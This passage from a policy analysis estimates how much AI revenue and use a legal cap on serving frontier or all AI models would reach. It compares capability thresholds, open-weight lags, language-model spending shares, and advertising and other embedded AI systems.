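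A cut at 150 would also separate models with nearly identical scores. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9, while the plausible range for each runs from about 147 to at least 157. That evidence can't justify banning one and allowing the other. Scores can also change when Epoch AI adds benchmarks, even if nobody has changed or retested the model. When Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November, scores for models stronger than GPT-4 shifted by about one point on average, and a shift of that size could move either of these two models across the cut. A workable law would need a margin, perhaps covering a model only when its whole range lies above the cut, and would have to specify a fixed version of the index.

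The index has two other weaknesses as a legal test, both of which Epoch AI acknowledges. A specialised model can be excellent in its own field and still score low. Developers can also tune models to do well on known benchmarks, and there is some evidence that open-weight developers do this more.

### How far open-weight models trail

The gap between open-weight and closed models shows how much capability a cap on the top closed models would leave freely available. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, measures this gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index. On December 3, 2026, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, level with Claude Fable 5.1. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

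Raschka points out that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That matters for forecasting risk, but customers would lose nothing from a cap on serving models they could never buy.

Other measurements give longer lags, especially for difficult or specialised work:

| Measurement | Lag |
|---|---|
| Raschka, best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 months |
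| Epoch AI, average on the ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity, summer 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an earlier model in that series performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only like the older Opus 4.5 on longer ones. AISI had previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

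The choice of test seems to explain much of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can't easily train for questions they haven't seen, so the private results are probably the better guide to unfamiliar work. Three or four months is reasonable for routine uses that resemble the public tests, but a business with harder problems can expect to fall back by more than half a year.

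### Fixed and moving lines

A fixed ECI cutoff goes out of date just as a fixed compute threshold does. GPT-5 set the mark of 150 in August 2025. Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash passed it four months later, and Kimi K2.6 passed it eight months after GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

A relative line, such as "the best models of the last six months," avoids this, but it has to depend on more than release date, or it would catch every small model released since the summer. One sensible version covers any model that scores higher than the best one on sale six months earlier. In mid-November 2026 the cut would have been near 159, GPT-5.5 Pro's score in the spring, and the cap would have covered Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. Another version covers models within seven points of the leader, which is half a year's progress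 on the long-run trend. The cut would then have been 167, and both models would have been exempt. The two cuts differ this much because scores rose about twice as fast as the trend between April and November.

A relative line also makes a model's legal status temporary. Raschka's measurements put Ergo, whose weights Amazon released on December 1, at a level that closed models had reached in early June. If the regulator used those measurements with the first version of the line, Ergo would be illegal to serve on its first day and legal about a week later, without any change to the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to wait until early March. Customers would lose up to six months of progress at any time but would get it back later, which they never would under a fixed line.

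A line that moves as models improve is easier to apply if it is based on test scores rather than training compute. Outsiders can test any model on sale, but they can't apply a rule such as "a tenth of the largest training run" unless someone knows how large that run was.

The regulator would also have to choose an index. Franzen reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. On the index that Raschka uses, K3.1 Pro only matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Epoch AI considers 99 percent likely to be weaker than GPT-6 Astra. A line between the two closed models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, could cover K3.1 Pro or exempt it, depending on which index the law adopted.

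### Matching the lines to market data

Most market data divide language models into open and closed, which does not match any of these lines. The table splits both groups further and shows where each part most likely falls. It counts only a model's own training, not the training of a larger model it learned from.

| Market category | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 | ECI 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
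| Top closed models (Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra) | Above | Above | Probably above | Uncertain | Above |
| Cheaper closed models (Haiku, Flash, mini) | Mostly above | Uncertain | Probably below | Below | Uncertain |
| Largest open-weight models (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Above | Probably above | Below | Below | Probably above |
| Mid-sized open-weight models (DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b) | Above | Below | Below | Below | Below |
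| Small open-weight models (under about 20 billion parameters) | Mostly below | Below | Below | Below | Below |

The ECI entry for Kimi K3.1 Pro is based on its match with Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index. Cheaper closed models are listed as "uncertain" because they may have newer versions than those in the May data.

Using the closed models' share of spending to estimate exposed revenue gives too low a figure at 10^24, because a line there would also ban most of the larger open-weight models. At 10^26 the estimate is too high, because the cheaper closed models would probably remain legal. At 10^25 both errors occur and partly cancel.

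An invented example shows how large the errors can be. Suppose that out of every $100 spent on language models, $60 goes to top closed models, $25 to cheaper closed ones, $5 to the largest open-weight models, $8 to mid-sized ones and $2 to small ones. The closed share is $85, but actual exposure is $98 with the line at 10^24, between $65 and $90 at 10^25, $60 at 10^26, and between $0 and $60 at 10^27. Most of the uncertainty at 10^25 comes from the cheaper closed models, because their developers don't publish training compute and usually don't report revenue for these models separately.

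## How much of the money spent on language models goes to frontier models?

Roughly 90% of the money spent on language models goes to closed models, even though open-weight models now process more text on some platforms. The share that goes to the very best closed models is much less certain. The evidence comes from online marketplaces, corporate card records and company accounts, which each cover a different part of the market.

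### Turning tokens into dollars

The best-documented spending shares are from 2025. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a gateway that lets customers use hundreds of models from different companies through one account. Nagle and Yue collected each model's daily input and output tokens from May to September 2025 and the prices providers charged. They identified open models by their links to Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models. OpenRouter does not publish revenue by model, so they estimated it by multiplying each model's tokens by the lowest price offered.

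Open models processed 20.7 percent of the tokens, ranging from 15 to 30 percent by week, but earned only 4.2 percent of the revenue. Closed models earned the other 95.8 percent.

Open models account for a smaller share of spending than of tokens because their prices are lower. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, according to Eastwood's article for MIT's business school, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* At those prices, out of every 100 million tokens, the 79.3 million from closed models would cost about $147.50 and the 20.7 million from open models about $4.80, which gives open models 3.1 percent of the money. The published figure is a little higher, probably because Nagle and Yue compare prices for input tokens alone but calculate revenue from both input and output.

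In general,

Open models' share of spending = s × k ÷ (s × k + 1 − s)

where s is their share of tokens and k is the price of an open token as a fraction of the price of a closed one. Working backwards from the 4.2 percent gives a k of about one sixth. The table shows how slowly money follows tokens when k is that low.

| Open share of tokens | Share of spending if k = 1/10 | If k = 1/6 | If k = 1/3 |
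|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 30% | 4% | 7% | 13% |
| 50% | 9% | 14% | 25% |
| 70% | 19% | 28% | 44% |

At a sixth of the price, open models would need 86 percent of all tokens to earn half the money.

### Open-weight models in 2026

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, runs a similar gateway and publishes the gateway's shares every month. The June figures come from its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and the July figures come from its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

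| Month in 2026 | Open-weight tokens | Open-weight spending | Anthropic tokens | Anthropic spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% | – | About 61% |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% | 32% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 30% | 65% |

These figures slightly understate open-weight use. Vercel counts only four Chinese developers that serve their own models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so its shares leave out OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen and any open model that another company hosts.

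Between April and June, open-weight models' share of tokens nearly tripled, but their share of spending did not rise noticeably. Most of the new volume went to DeepSeek, whose cheapest model, V4 Flash, costs a sixteenth of the gateway's average price. V4 Flash processed nearly a fifth of all tokens in July, which at that price is little more than 1 percent of spending.

July was different because customers started buying more expensive open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and Vercel attributes more than 90 percent of the growth in open-weight spending share to Moonshot and Z.ai. In the formula, k rose from about a tenth in June to a sixth in July. Open-weight models can therefore gain revenue quickly when they compete for harder work, but they do so by becoming larger and more expensive, which brings them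 closer to a legal threshold.

The open-weight share of Vercel's tokens then reached a record 62 percent on August 22, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). That figure covers a single day and may include open models from more companies than the monthly index does. At June and July prices, open-weight models would have accounted for 14 to 21 percent of spending that day.

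OpenRouter has changed even more. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026), a venture capitalist's post from June, updated in August, reports that open-weight models handled 69 percent of the tokens whose model could be classified as open or closed, up from about 21 percent a year earlier. At the same price ratios, that share would account for 19 to 27 percent of the money, leaving closed models with about three quarters or more.

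An expensive model's share of spending can also be much larger than its share of tokens. For the week of August 10, Tunguz calculates an average price of about $0.50 per million tokens for the models that carried most of OpenRouter's volume, against $20 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If a model at the higher price handled 2 percent of the tokens and the rest were sold at the lower price, that model would account for 45 percent of spending.

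### What the gateways miss

Gateways handle only a small part of the market. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, a profile from a firm that researches private companies, estimates that OpenRouter was earning $140 million a year in July from a fee of about 5 percent. That implies customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year through OpenRouter. Anthropic and OpenAI together were bringing in more than $100 billion a year at about the same time, including some of that $2.8 billion.

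The firms that use gateways are also unusual. Ramp, an American corporate card company, tracks which of its customers pay for routing or model-serving platforms. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* put the share at 4.5 percent of AI-spending businesses in January and 5.8 percent in June, and reported that most of these firms use AI intensively. By August the share was 6.4 percent, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). Even that figure overstates open-weight adoption because these platforms also sell closed models.

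Gateway customers switch models readily. On Vercel, changing models takes one line of code, and three quarters of teams with substantial use in both June and July changed at least a tenth of their model mix in a month. Nagle and Yue think OpenRouter's data probably overstate open models' share because people who join it are looking for alternatives. They acknowledge that the data also leave out open models that companies run on their own machines and closed models that companies buy directly from the developer.

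Self-hosting affects token shares more than spending shares, because a firm running a downloaded model pays for chips, electricity and engineers but not for tokens. A cap on all AI serving would still stop this use, so the full cost of the cap includes the value of self-hosted use, even though that value never appears as language-model revenue.

Subscriptions are a much larger omission. Most people who pay OpenAI subscribe to ChatGPT, and their money never passes through a gateway such as OpenRouter. In one week of September 2025, Anthropic's models earned $2.70 million on OpenRouter and OpenAI's earned $359,000, yet OpenAI was several times larger as a company. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which cites reporting on OpenAI's audited accounts. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of that year was about $2.6 billion,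 judging by the growth rate in Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, and Nagle and Yue use advertised prices, so neither platform's spending figures reflect the discounts that large customers often negotiate. If closed models actually sold for 30 percent below list price and open ones sold at list price, the closed share of Vercel's July spending would fall only from 91 to 88 percent.

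### What the companies earn

Company accounts cover the direct contracts and subscriptions that gateways miss. Anthropic published its accounts in the autumn because it was preparing to go public. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, slightly more than half of it in the third quarter. The quarterly figures are unaudited, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said that about 80 percent of revenue came from businesses.

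The latest figure for OpenAI comes from an August Financial Times article, as relayed by a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026). The article put OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion and Anthropic's at $65 billion in July. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than revenue over the past twelve months. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue supports the $65 billion estimate, since four such quarters would total almost $68 billion.

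Companies that host open-weight models publish token counts more readily than revenue. According to company figures collected by Constellation Research, Fireworks AI processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day and Together AI more than 400 trillion a month. Their combined volume is about 1,600 trillion tokens a month, more than six times OpenRouter's.

A rough price gives their likely revenue. One option is the $0.23 per million tokens that open models cost on OpenRouter in 2025. Another starts from Ramp's average price for American businesses, $0.68 per million tokens in September 2026. Open-weight tokens on Vercel cost about 24 percent of the average there in July, and 24 percent of $0.68 is $0.16. At those two prices,

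19,200 trillion tokens a year × $0.16 to $0.23 per million = $3.1 billion to $4.4 billion a year

This is only 3 to 4 percent of what Anthropic and OpenAI bring in, and the estimate may be too high if the hosts give large discounts. It is still more than the total spending on OpenRouter. Fireworks reports that more than 95 percent of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data, a use that Nagle and Yue exclude from their study.

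Chinese developers' share of spending is harder to estimate. DeepSeek accounted for about a quarter of Vercel's tokens in July but very little of the spending, while Moonshot accounted for 2.3 percent of spending. We can learn almost nothing about sales inside China from American gateways and card records. That gap matters little for a cap adopted by the United States alone, but a treaty that included China would put at risk revenue that is missing from all of these figures.

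Google's model revenue is the other large gap, because it comes through cloud contracts, subscriptions and advertising. A survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, summarised by kcalhoon, put Anthropic at 40 percent of business spending on language models, OpenAI at 27 percent and Google at 21 percent. Together they had 88 percent, and the rest went to xAI, Mistral and every supplier of open-weight models. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter, so it is not neutral, but its total is close to the share held by closed models on Vercel.

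A few customers provide most of this revenue. Fortune (2026) reports that the top 1 percent of spenders in Ramp's data account for about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. According to Ramp's revised figures, these firms spent about $8,000 per employee on AI in July, while the median firm spent $11.95. The immediate cost of a frontier-only cap would therefore fall on relatively few companies, many of them technology firms.

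### How much of the closed share belongs to flagships?

Much of the closed models' volume comes from the cheaper tiers. On May 2, 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash accounted for a third of the traffic on Vercel's gateway, according to the company's live rankings (Vercel, 2026). Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and a fast version of Grok together accounted for 47 percent, while Anthropic's two most popular Opus models had a combined share of less than 11 percent.

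Spending is much more concentrated in the top models, at least for Anthropic. The table shows spending by model family, based on Ramp's July breakdown of spending on Anthropic, which Willison reproduces. Fable was the most expensive family, followed by Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The ten models listed account for only 63 percent of the total. The rest is probably mostly subscriptions, which don't belong to any one model, so the last column gives each family's share of the spending that Ramp could assign.

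| Anthropic model family | Share of all spending | Share of assigned spending |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Opus (five versions) | 40.8% | 64.8% |
| Sonnet (three versions) | 13.2% | 21.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Not assigned to a listed model | 37.0% | – |

The share of spending that a frontier cap would cover depends heavily on whether its threshold includes Opus. Fable 5 was Anthropic's strongest model that month, but Opus 4.8 brought in more than three times as much revenue. A threshold just above Opus 4.8 would have covered about an eighth of the assigned spending, while one below the whole Opus family would have covered more than three quarters.

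Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses a separate set of token records, gives similar figures for Fable and adds OpenAI. Fable 5 made up 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of the money they spent there. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, made up 25 percent of OpenAI's tokens and 23 percent of the money. Sol's share of the money is oddly low for a flagship, possibly because its users send the same long documents repeatedly and developers charge less for text a model has recently processed.

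Fable 5's revenue in this sample was about 75 percent of Sol's. If it made up 11.4 percent of Anthropic's revenue and Sol's made up 23 percent of OpenAI's, Anthropic's total in the sample must have been about 1.5 times OpenAI's. The Financial Times figures give a ratio of 1.6, so the sample seems to reflect the two companies' relative revenues fairly well. However, it contains more technology firms than Ramp's usual data, and Ramp expects that Fable was even less popular elsewhere.

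Vercel's customers spent more on Fable. It accounted for 13.2 percent of all spending on the gateway in July, or about a fifth of spending on Anthropic models, even though customers could switch to a cheaper Anthropic model by changing one line of code. Many gateway users are developers building coding agents, a category in which Anthropic received more than 80 percent of spending. These customers may have more work that needs the strongest model, but Vercel's use of list prices may also inflate Fable's share.

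Ramp also tracks Opus, Fable and Sol as a group. Their share of tokens peaked at 53 percent in August and fell to 45 percent by early September, as some firms made cheaper models the default for their staff. Their share of spending depends on how their token prices compare with those of other models. If the prices were the same, the group accounted for 45 to 53 percent of spending. If the group's tokens cost twice as much, which was about the price difference between Fable and Anthropic's other models, it accounted for 62 to 69 percent.

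Models bring in most of their revenue soon after release. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), an analysis of the company's share-sale documents. On Vercel's gateway, models added within the previous six months handled 81 percent of July's tokens. Many of those tokens went to cheap new models, so defining frontier models by release date alone would expose far more revenue to a cap than defining them by test scores.

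Subscriptions are the hardest revenue to assign to particular models. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, ChatGPT and the company's agents use the same underlying frontier models, but a subscriber pays one fee for access to several models and may send most requests to a cheap one. If a cap removed the flagship, some subscribers would keep paying and others would cancel, so any fixed rule for dividing the fee is somewhat arbitrary. The cautious approach is to calculate exposure twice, once dividing subscriptions in proportion to token sales and once counting them in full.

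Customers have already lost access to a flagship model once, briefly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and within four days customers on Vercel were sending it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8. A US export-control order then forced Anthropic to suspend access until July 1. Spending on Vercel's gateway still grew by 27 percent in June. This is weak evidence about the cost of a cap, because customers had barely begun to depend on the model, but it shows that most spending in mid-2026 did not yet depend on the newest flagship.

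### Exposed revenue under two lines

If only flagship models count as frontier, the calculation starts with $105 billion in annualised revenue, $65 billion at Anthropic and $40 billion at OpenAI. The low estimate counts only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using Ramp's figures for their shares, 11.4 and 23 percent respectively. It divides subscription revenue in the same proportions.

The middle estimate also counts the Opus family as frontier models. Fable and Opus together had 77.5 percent of Anthropic's assigned spending, so the estimate applies that share to the whole company. OpenAI's share stays at 23 percent.

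The high estimate also counts all subscription spending as exposed. For Anthropic, adding the whole unassigned 37 percent to the 48.8 percent of all spending that went to Fable and Opus gives 85.8 percent. The August figure for OpenAI doesn't separate token sales from subscriptions, so this estimate assumes that subscriptions bring in 70 percent of the company's revenue. Adding 23 percent of the other 30 percent gives about 77 percent.

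| Estimate for a flagship line | Anthropic | OpenAI | Total | Share of $105 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | $7.4 billion | $9.2 billion | $16.6 billion | 16% |
| Middle: Opus as well | $50.3 billion | $9.2 billion | $59.5 billion | 57% |
| High: all subscriptions as well | $55.8 billion | $30.8 billion | $86.6 billion | 82% |

The middle estimate agrees with Ramp's token shares for the same group of models, which imply that the group receives between 45 and 69 percent of spending. It is probably the best estimate to use if the cutoff for frontier models is set a little below the top of the market.

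A line that catches nearly all closed models depends on a different number, the closed share of the whole market. The high estimate compares the $105 billion with the lower figure for the two open-weight hosts:

105 ÷ (105 + 3.1) = 97 percent

Including Google's revenue would raise this figure, while including other hosts and the Chinese developers would lower it. The low estimate assumes the whole market resembles Vercel's gateway on August 22, when open-weight models took 21 percent of spending and closed models took 79 percent. That 79 percent is almost certainly too low for the whole market, because gateway customers are unusually willing to use open models and don't buy subscriptions there. If the smallest closed models fell below the frontier threshold and made up the same share of closed-model spending as Haiku does of spending at Anthropic, the low estimate would fall by about 2 percent,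 to 77 percent.

Multiplying the flagship shares by the closed share puts both lines on the same scale. This assumes that Google, xAI and other closed developers split their revenue between tiers roughly as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Google probably earns a larger share of its revenue from cheap models, which would lower the flagship figures.

| Exposed out of every $100 spent on language models | Low | High |
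|---|---|---|
| Line that catches only flagships | $13 (16% of $79) | $80 (82% of $97) |
| Line that catches nearly all closed models | $77 (98% of $79) | $97 |

The ranges overlap slightly because the low and high columns assume different market shares for open-weight models. Under any one set of assumptions, a cap on flagship models alone exposes less spending than a cap on nearly all closed models. In the middle estimate, the flagship cap exposes $45 to $55 of every $100, and extending it to nearly all closed models would add roughly $30 to $40.

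Most of the uncertainty in the flagship estimate comes from which models the law counts as flagships, which a legislature can decide, rather than from poor data. Including Opus adds about $43 billion a year to the exposed revenue, while counting all subscriptions adds $27 billion. The range for closed models is narrower because even the highest estimate of open-weight models' share of spending is small.

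These figures are for the summer of 2026, and newer models have since succeeded all three groups of flagship models. The figures also exclude the largest open-weight models. A threshold of 10^25 training FLOP would probably include Kimi K3, which would add about $2 per $100, judging by Moonshot's share of Vercel's spending.

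## What other AI would a cap on all serving reach?

The revenue figures so far cover AI that companies sell by the token or by subscription. Much of the AI in daily use is not sold separately. It chooses adverts, orders social-media feeds, flags suspicious card payments and transcribes speech inside products that people get for free or pay for in other ways. Only a universal cap would reach most of it. Advertising is the largest of these uses for which companies publish figures.

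### How an advert wins its place

When someone opens Instagram, Meta has a fraction of a second to choose from millions of adverts. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper on Meta's software for AI chips, describes how the company does this in three stages. Simple models first cut the millions of candidates to between 10,000 and 100,000. An early ranking stage shortens the list further, and the heaviest models then rank what remains in under a tenth of a second.

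The final models predict how likely this person is to click on each advert or buy the product. In simplified form, Meta multiplies that probability by what the advertiser offers to pay. If a shoe shop offers $20 per sale and the model predicts a 0.1 percent chance of one, showing its advert is worth 2 cents on average. If a games company offers $5 per download and the predicted chance is 0.6 percent, its advert is worth 3 cents and wins. The shoe advert might win for another person. If Meta knew only the average chances, it would show everyone the same advert and earn less.

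The prediction depends on the user, what they have just done and which adverts are running, so most of the computation must be repeated for every page view. Companies can do some of it in advance. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a large model that reads thousands of a user's past actions and stores a summary as a list of numbers. A smaller live model then combines this summary with the candidate adverts. Running the large model is also inference, but no user is waiting for its output, so a cap that counted only responses to users would miss it.

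Feeds and search results go through similar stages, with posts or web pages in place of adverts.

### Small calculations, large models

Meta's recommendation systems perform trillions of inferences a day, according to *KernelEvolve*, but each can be very small. *RankUp* (2026) describes a working advertising model with about 100 million parameters, which needs roughly 70 billion operations for a batch of 300 predictions. The 100-billion-parameter language model from the earlier example needs almost three times as many operations to produce one token.

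The newest ranking models are much bigger. In a March engineering post, Meta (2026) describes one with around a trillion parameters that performs on the order of 10 billion operations per token and responds in about 100 milliseconds. Most of its parameters sit in look-up tables, and each prediction uses only a few of the entries, so the model does far less arithmetic than it would if it used every parameter.

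Some of these models may be large enough to fall under a frontier-only cap. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) says the company trains GEM, the central model behind its advertising system, on several thousand of the latest chips at 20 to 25 percent of their full speed. If that means 4,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, GEM would pass 10^24 training FLOP in about six days, 10^25 in about nine weeks, and 10^26 in almost two years. Meta also quadrupled GEM's training compute in 12 months.

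A threshold at 10^24 would therefore almost certainly cover GEM, and one at 10^25 might. If Meta's smaller advertising models learn from GEM, Aguirre's definition would also count GEM's training towards their totals. Tencent updates the model in *LFM4Ads* (2025) whenever a user reacts to an advert, so its training total keeps growing. A government that wanted a frontier cap to cover only general-purpose models would have to write that into the law or set the threshold by test scores, since those tests can't be run on advertising models.

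### Revenue that AI supports and revenue that it creates

Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion. It launched what its chief executive called its first frontier model that same quarter, so its advertising business had grown to nearly this size without one. A year earlier, advertising brought in $50.1 billion of the company's $51.2 billion in revenue, according to MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). If advertising's share is still 98 percent, Meta now earns about $253 billion a year from adverts.

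Google's search business is the same size. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives its revenue for the quarter as $63.35 billion, or $253 billion a year at that rate. Together, the two companies earn about $506 billion a year from advertising that depends at least partly on AI ranking, nearly five times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. YouTube, Amazon and the Chinese platforms would add to this.

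Companies would keep some of that income under a universal cap. Google could still match adverts to the words people type, which reveal a lot about what they want to buy. Social-media feeds depend more on AI because users don't type a request, but a company could still show recent posts and sell adverts by age group or location.

Companies publish what they gain from better ranking. PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* covers a 2025 trial of a live model that used more compute. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) tests a new system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with over 400 million users. In the table, a conversion is a purchase or another action the advertiser wants.

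| Change | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Meta, larger live model in the 2025 trial | Over 2% more conversions on Instagram |
| Meta, trillion-parameter ranking model | 3% more conversions on Instagram, among targeted users |
| Meta, models of users' past actions, with other improvements | 6% more conversions on Instagram, 3% on Facebook |
| Kuaishou, new advertising system | Up to 4.2% more advertising revenue |
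| Tencent, *LFM4Ads* | 0.4% to 2.5% more sales |

Meta's figures probably overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. More importantly, all these tests compare a new AI system with an older one, not with having no AI. A ban would cause a much larger loss than any single gain because it would undo many past improvements at once. If advertising revenue today reflects ten past upgrades that each raised it by 3 percent, undoing all ten would reduce it by 26 percent, though the number ten is a guess.

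Google's accounts show how such a loss would happen. In the third quarter, people clicked on 8 percent more of its adverts than a year earlier, and advertisers paid 4 percent more per click (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Multiplying the two gives growth of 12 percent, which matches the growth in search revenue. With worse predictions, fewer people would click, and advertisers would bid less for clicks that rarely led to a sale. If the number of clicks and the price per click each fell by 10 percent, revenue would fall by 19 percent.

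Society would lose less than the advertising companies would, because advertisers who got less from Instagram would move part of their budgets to television, newspapers or shop discounts.

### Ranking under a cut or a freeze

The difference between a ban and a cut matters even more for advertising than for language models, because a company can rank adverts with a much smaller model and still serve every page. The model in *RankUp* has about 100 million parameters and replaced production systems a tenth of that size. Meta finds that performance rises with the logarithm of compute, so each halving of compute lowers performance by about the same amount. If a tenfold increase in compute had raised revenue by 3 percent, a 90 percent cut would lower it by about 3 percent and a 99 percent cut by about 6 percent.

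Some systems already adjust this way. Kuaishou's system considers fewer possible adverts when traffic is heavy, and Meta sends requests to models of different complexity. A deep cut would be far harder on a customer who needs a long answer from a language model.

A freeze on the number of requests would also restrict advertising only gradually, because Google's paid clicks are growing by 8 percent a year. By comparison, the number of tokens its language models process grew sevenfold in the year to May. A freeze on compute would mainly stop advertising companies from moving to larger models, and each missed upgrade might cost them a few percent of revenue.

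### Language models inside other products

Google's token count shows how much language-model use has no listed price. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), put the monthly total across all the company's products and services at 9.7 trillion tokens in 2024, about 480 trillion in 2025 and more than 3,200 trillion in May 2026.

Developers and businesses that use Google's models through its APIs account for part of Google's total. In May they used about 19 billion tokens a minute, or about 830 trillion a month. Google's own programmers used about 90 trillion more. If the total includes both groups, about 2,300 trillion tokens a month remain for the Gemini app, search summaries and other products. That is well above the 1,600 trillion that Fireworks and Together, the two large hosts of open-weight models, process combined. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year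 to pass 1bn*, reports that paid API traffic has since grown, to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October.

Some of the remaining tokens go to people who subscribe to the Gemini app, but most users of search summaries pay nothing. The 2,300 trillion tokens a month would be worth about $4 billion a year at $0.16 per million, the low price for open-weight tokens used earlier, and $19 billion at the $0.68 average that American businesses pay.

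Their effect on advertising may be larger. Pichai says people search more when they use the AI features. If those features caused all of the past year's growth in search revenue, they would be bringing in $27 billion a year. That is probably too high, because search was growing before Google added summaries. But it could be too low if Google would otherwise have lost users to chatbots.

Google doesn't publish the size or training compute of the models behind these products, so it is unclear whether a frontier-only cap would cover them. Pichai announced in May that Gemini 3.5 Flash was available across Google's products. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) called the Flash series a "workhorse" and said that the cost of an AI response in search had fallen to its lowest level since launch. That suggests a model well below the largest. But Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities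 Index, so it would still count as frontier if the line were set at 150, though not at 160. The short summaries above ordinary search results may come from an even smaller model.

If a frontier cap did cover the model in search, Google could switch to a cheaper one, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which it released in July. Under a universal ban, the 2.5 billion people who see AI summaries each month would go back to a list of links, and Google would also have to rank those links without AI.

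### Cars, scans and phones

Other specialised systems vary widely in how much depends on the model.

| Use | What a universal ban would leave |
|---|---|
| Self-driving taxis | No service, unless a person drives |
| Card-fraud detection | Fixed rules and staff checks |
| Reading medical scans | Doctors working without AI assistance |
| Speech recognition and translation | Typing, human interpreters and translators |
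| Protein-structure prediction | Laboratory methods and predictions already published |

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, could not carry a passenger without running its models continuously. Protein research would lose less, since scientists could still look up the more than 200 million structures that AlphaFold has already predicted. However, they could not get predictions for newly designed proteins, which matter to firms such as Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Pichai reports that Isomorphic has raised over $2 billion.

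In several of these fields, revenue is a poor measure of what a cap would cost. A bank pays little to check a card payment with a small model. Without the check, it would have to accept more fraud or refuse more honest customers, and either could cost far more than the computation. A hospital that lost its scan-reading software might keep the same income while patients waited longer for results.

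Models on phones and laptops are even harder to value. People have downloaded Google's Gemma models, which are small enough to run on local devices, more than 900 million times, but this doesn't show how many people use them, because one developer may download a model many times and another may never use it. Phones also run built-in models for dictation, photographs and typing suggestions. These features help sell the phone but earn no separate revenue, and a government would struggle to check whether people had stopped using them.

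### What the law calls AI

The legal definition of AI could change the cost of a universal cap more than any of these estimates. Scher and colleagues propose explicit exceptions for safe, application-specific AI, such as self-driving cars. Their exceptions apply to restrictions on research, because their agreement leaves existing models in service. A cap on all serving could use the same principle to spare self-driving cars, medical scans and fraud checks.

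Advertising is a harder case because governments might disagree about whether a model that only ranks adverts, though narrow in purpose, benefits society enough to deserve an exception. Advertising models are also becoming less narrow. PPC Land reports that Meta has eliminated about 100 of them since 2023 by merging them into larger models that work across several products and goals. Kuaishou's new system generates its choices piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. A legal definition based on design could therefore cover systems that a definition based on purpose would exempt.

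Search summaries raise the opposite problem, because they use a general-purpose model for a specific job. Google would lose the summaries if the exception depended on the type of model. An exception based on use would let Google keep them, but other companies could then try to describe almost any chatbot as a collection of specific applications.

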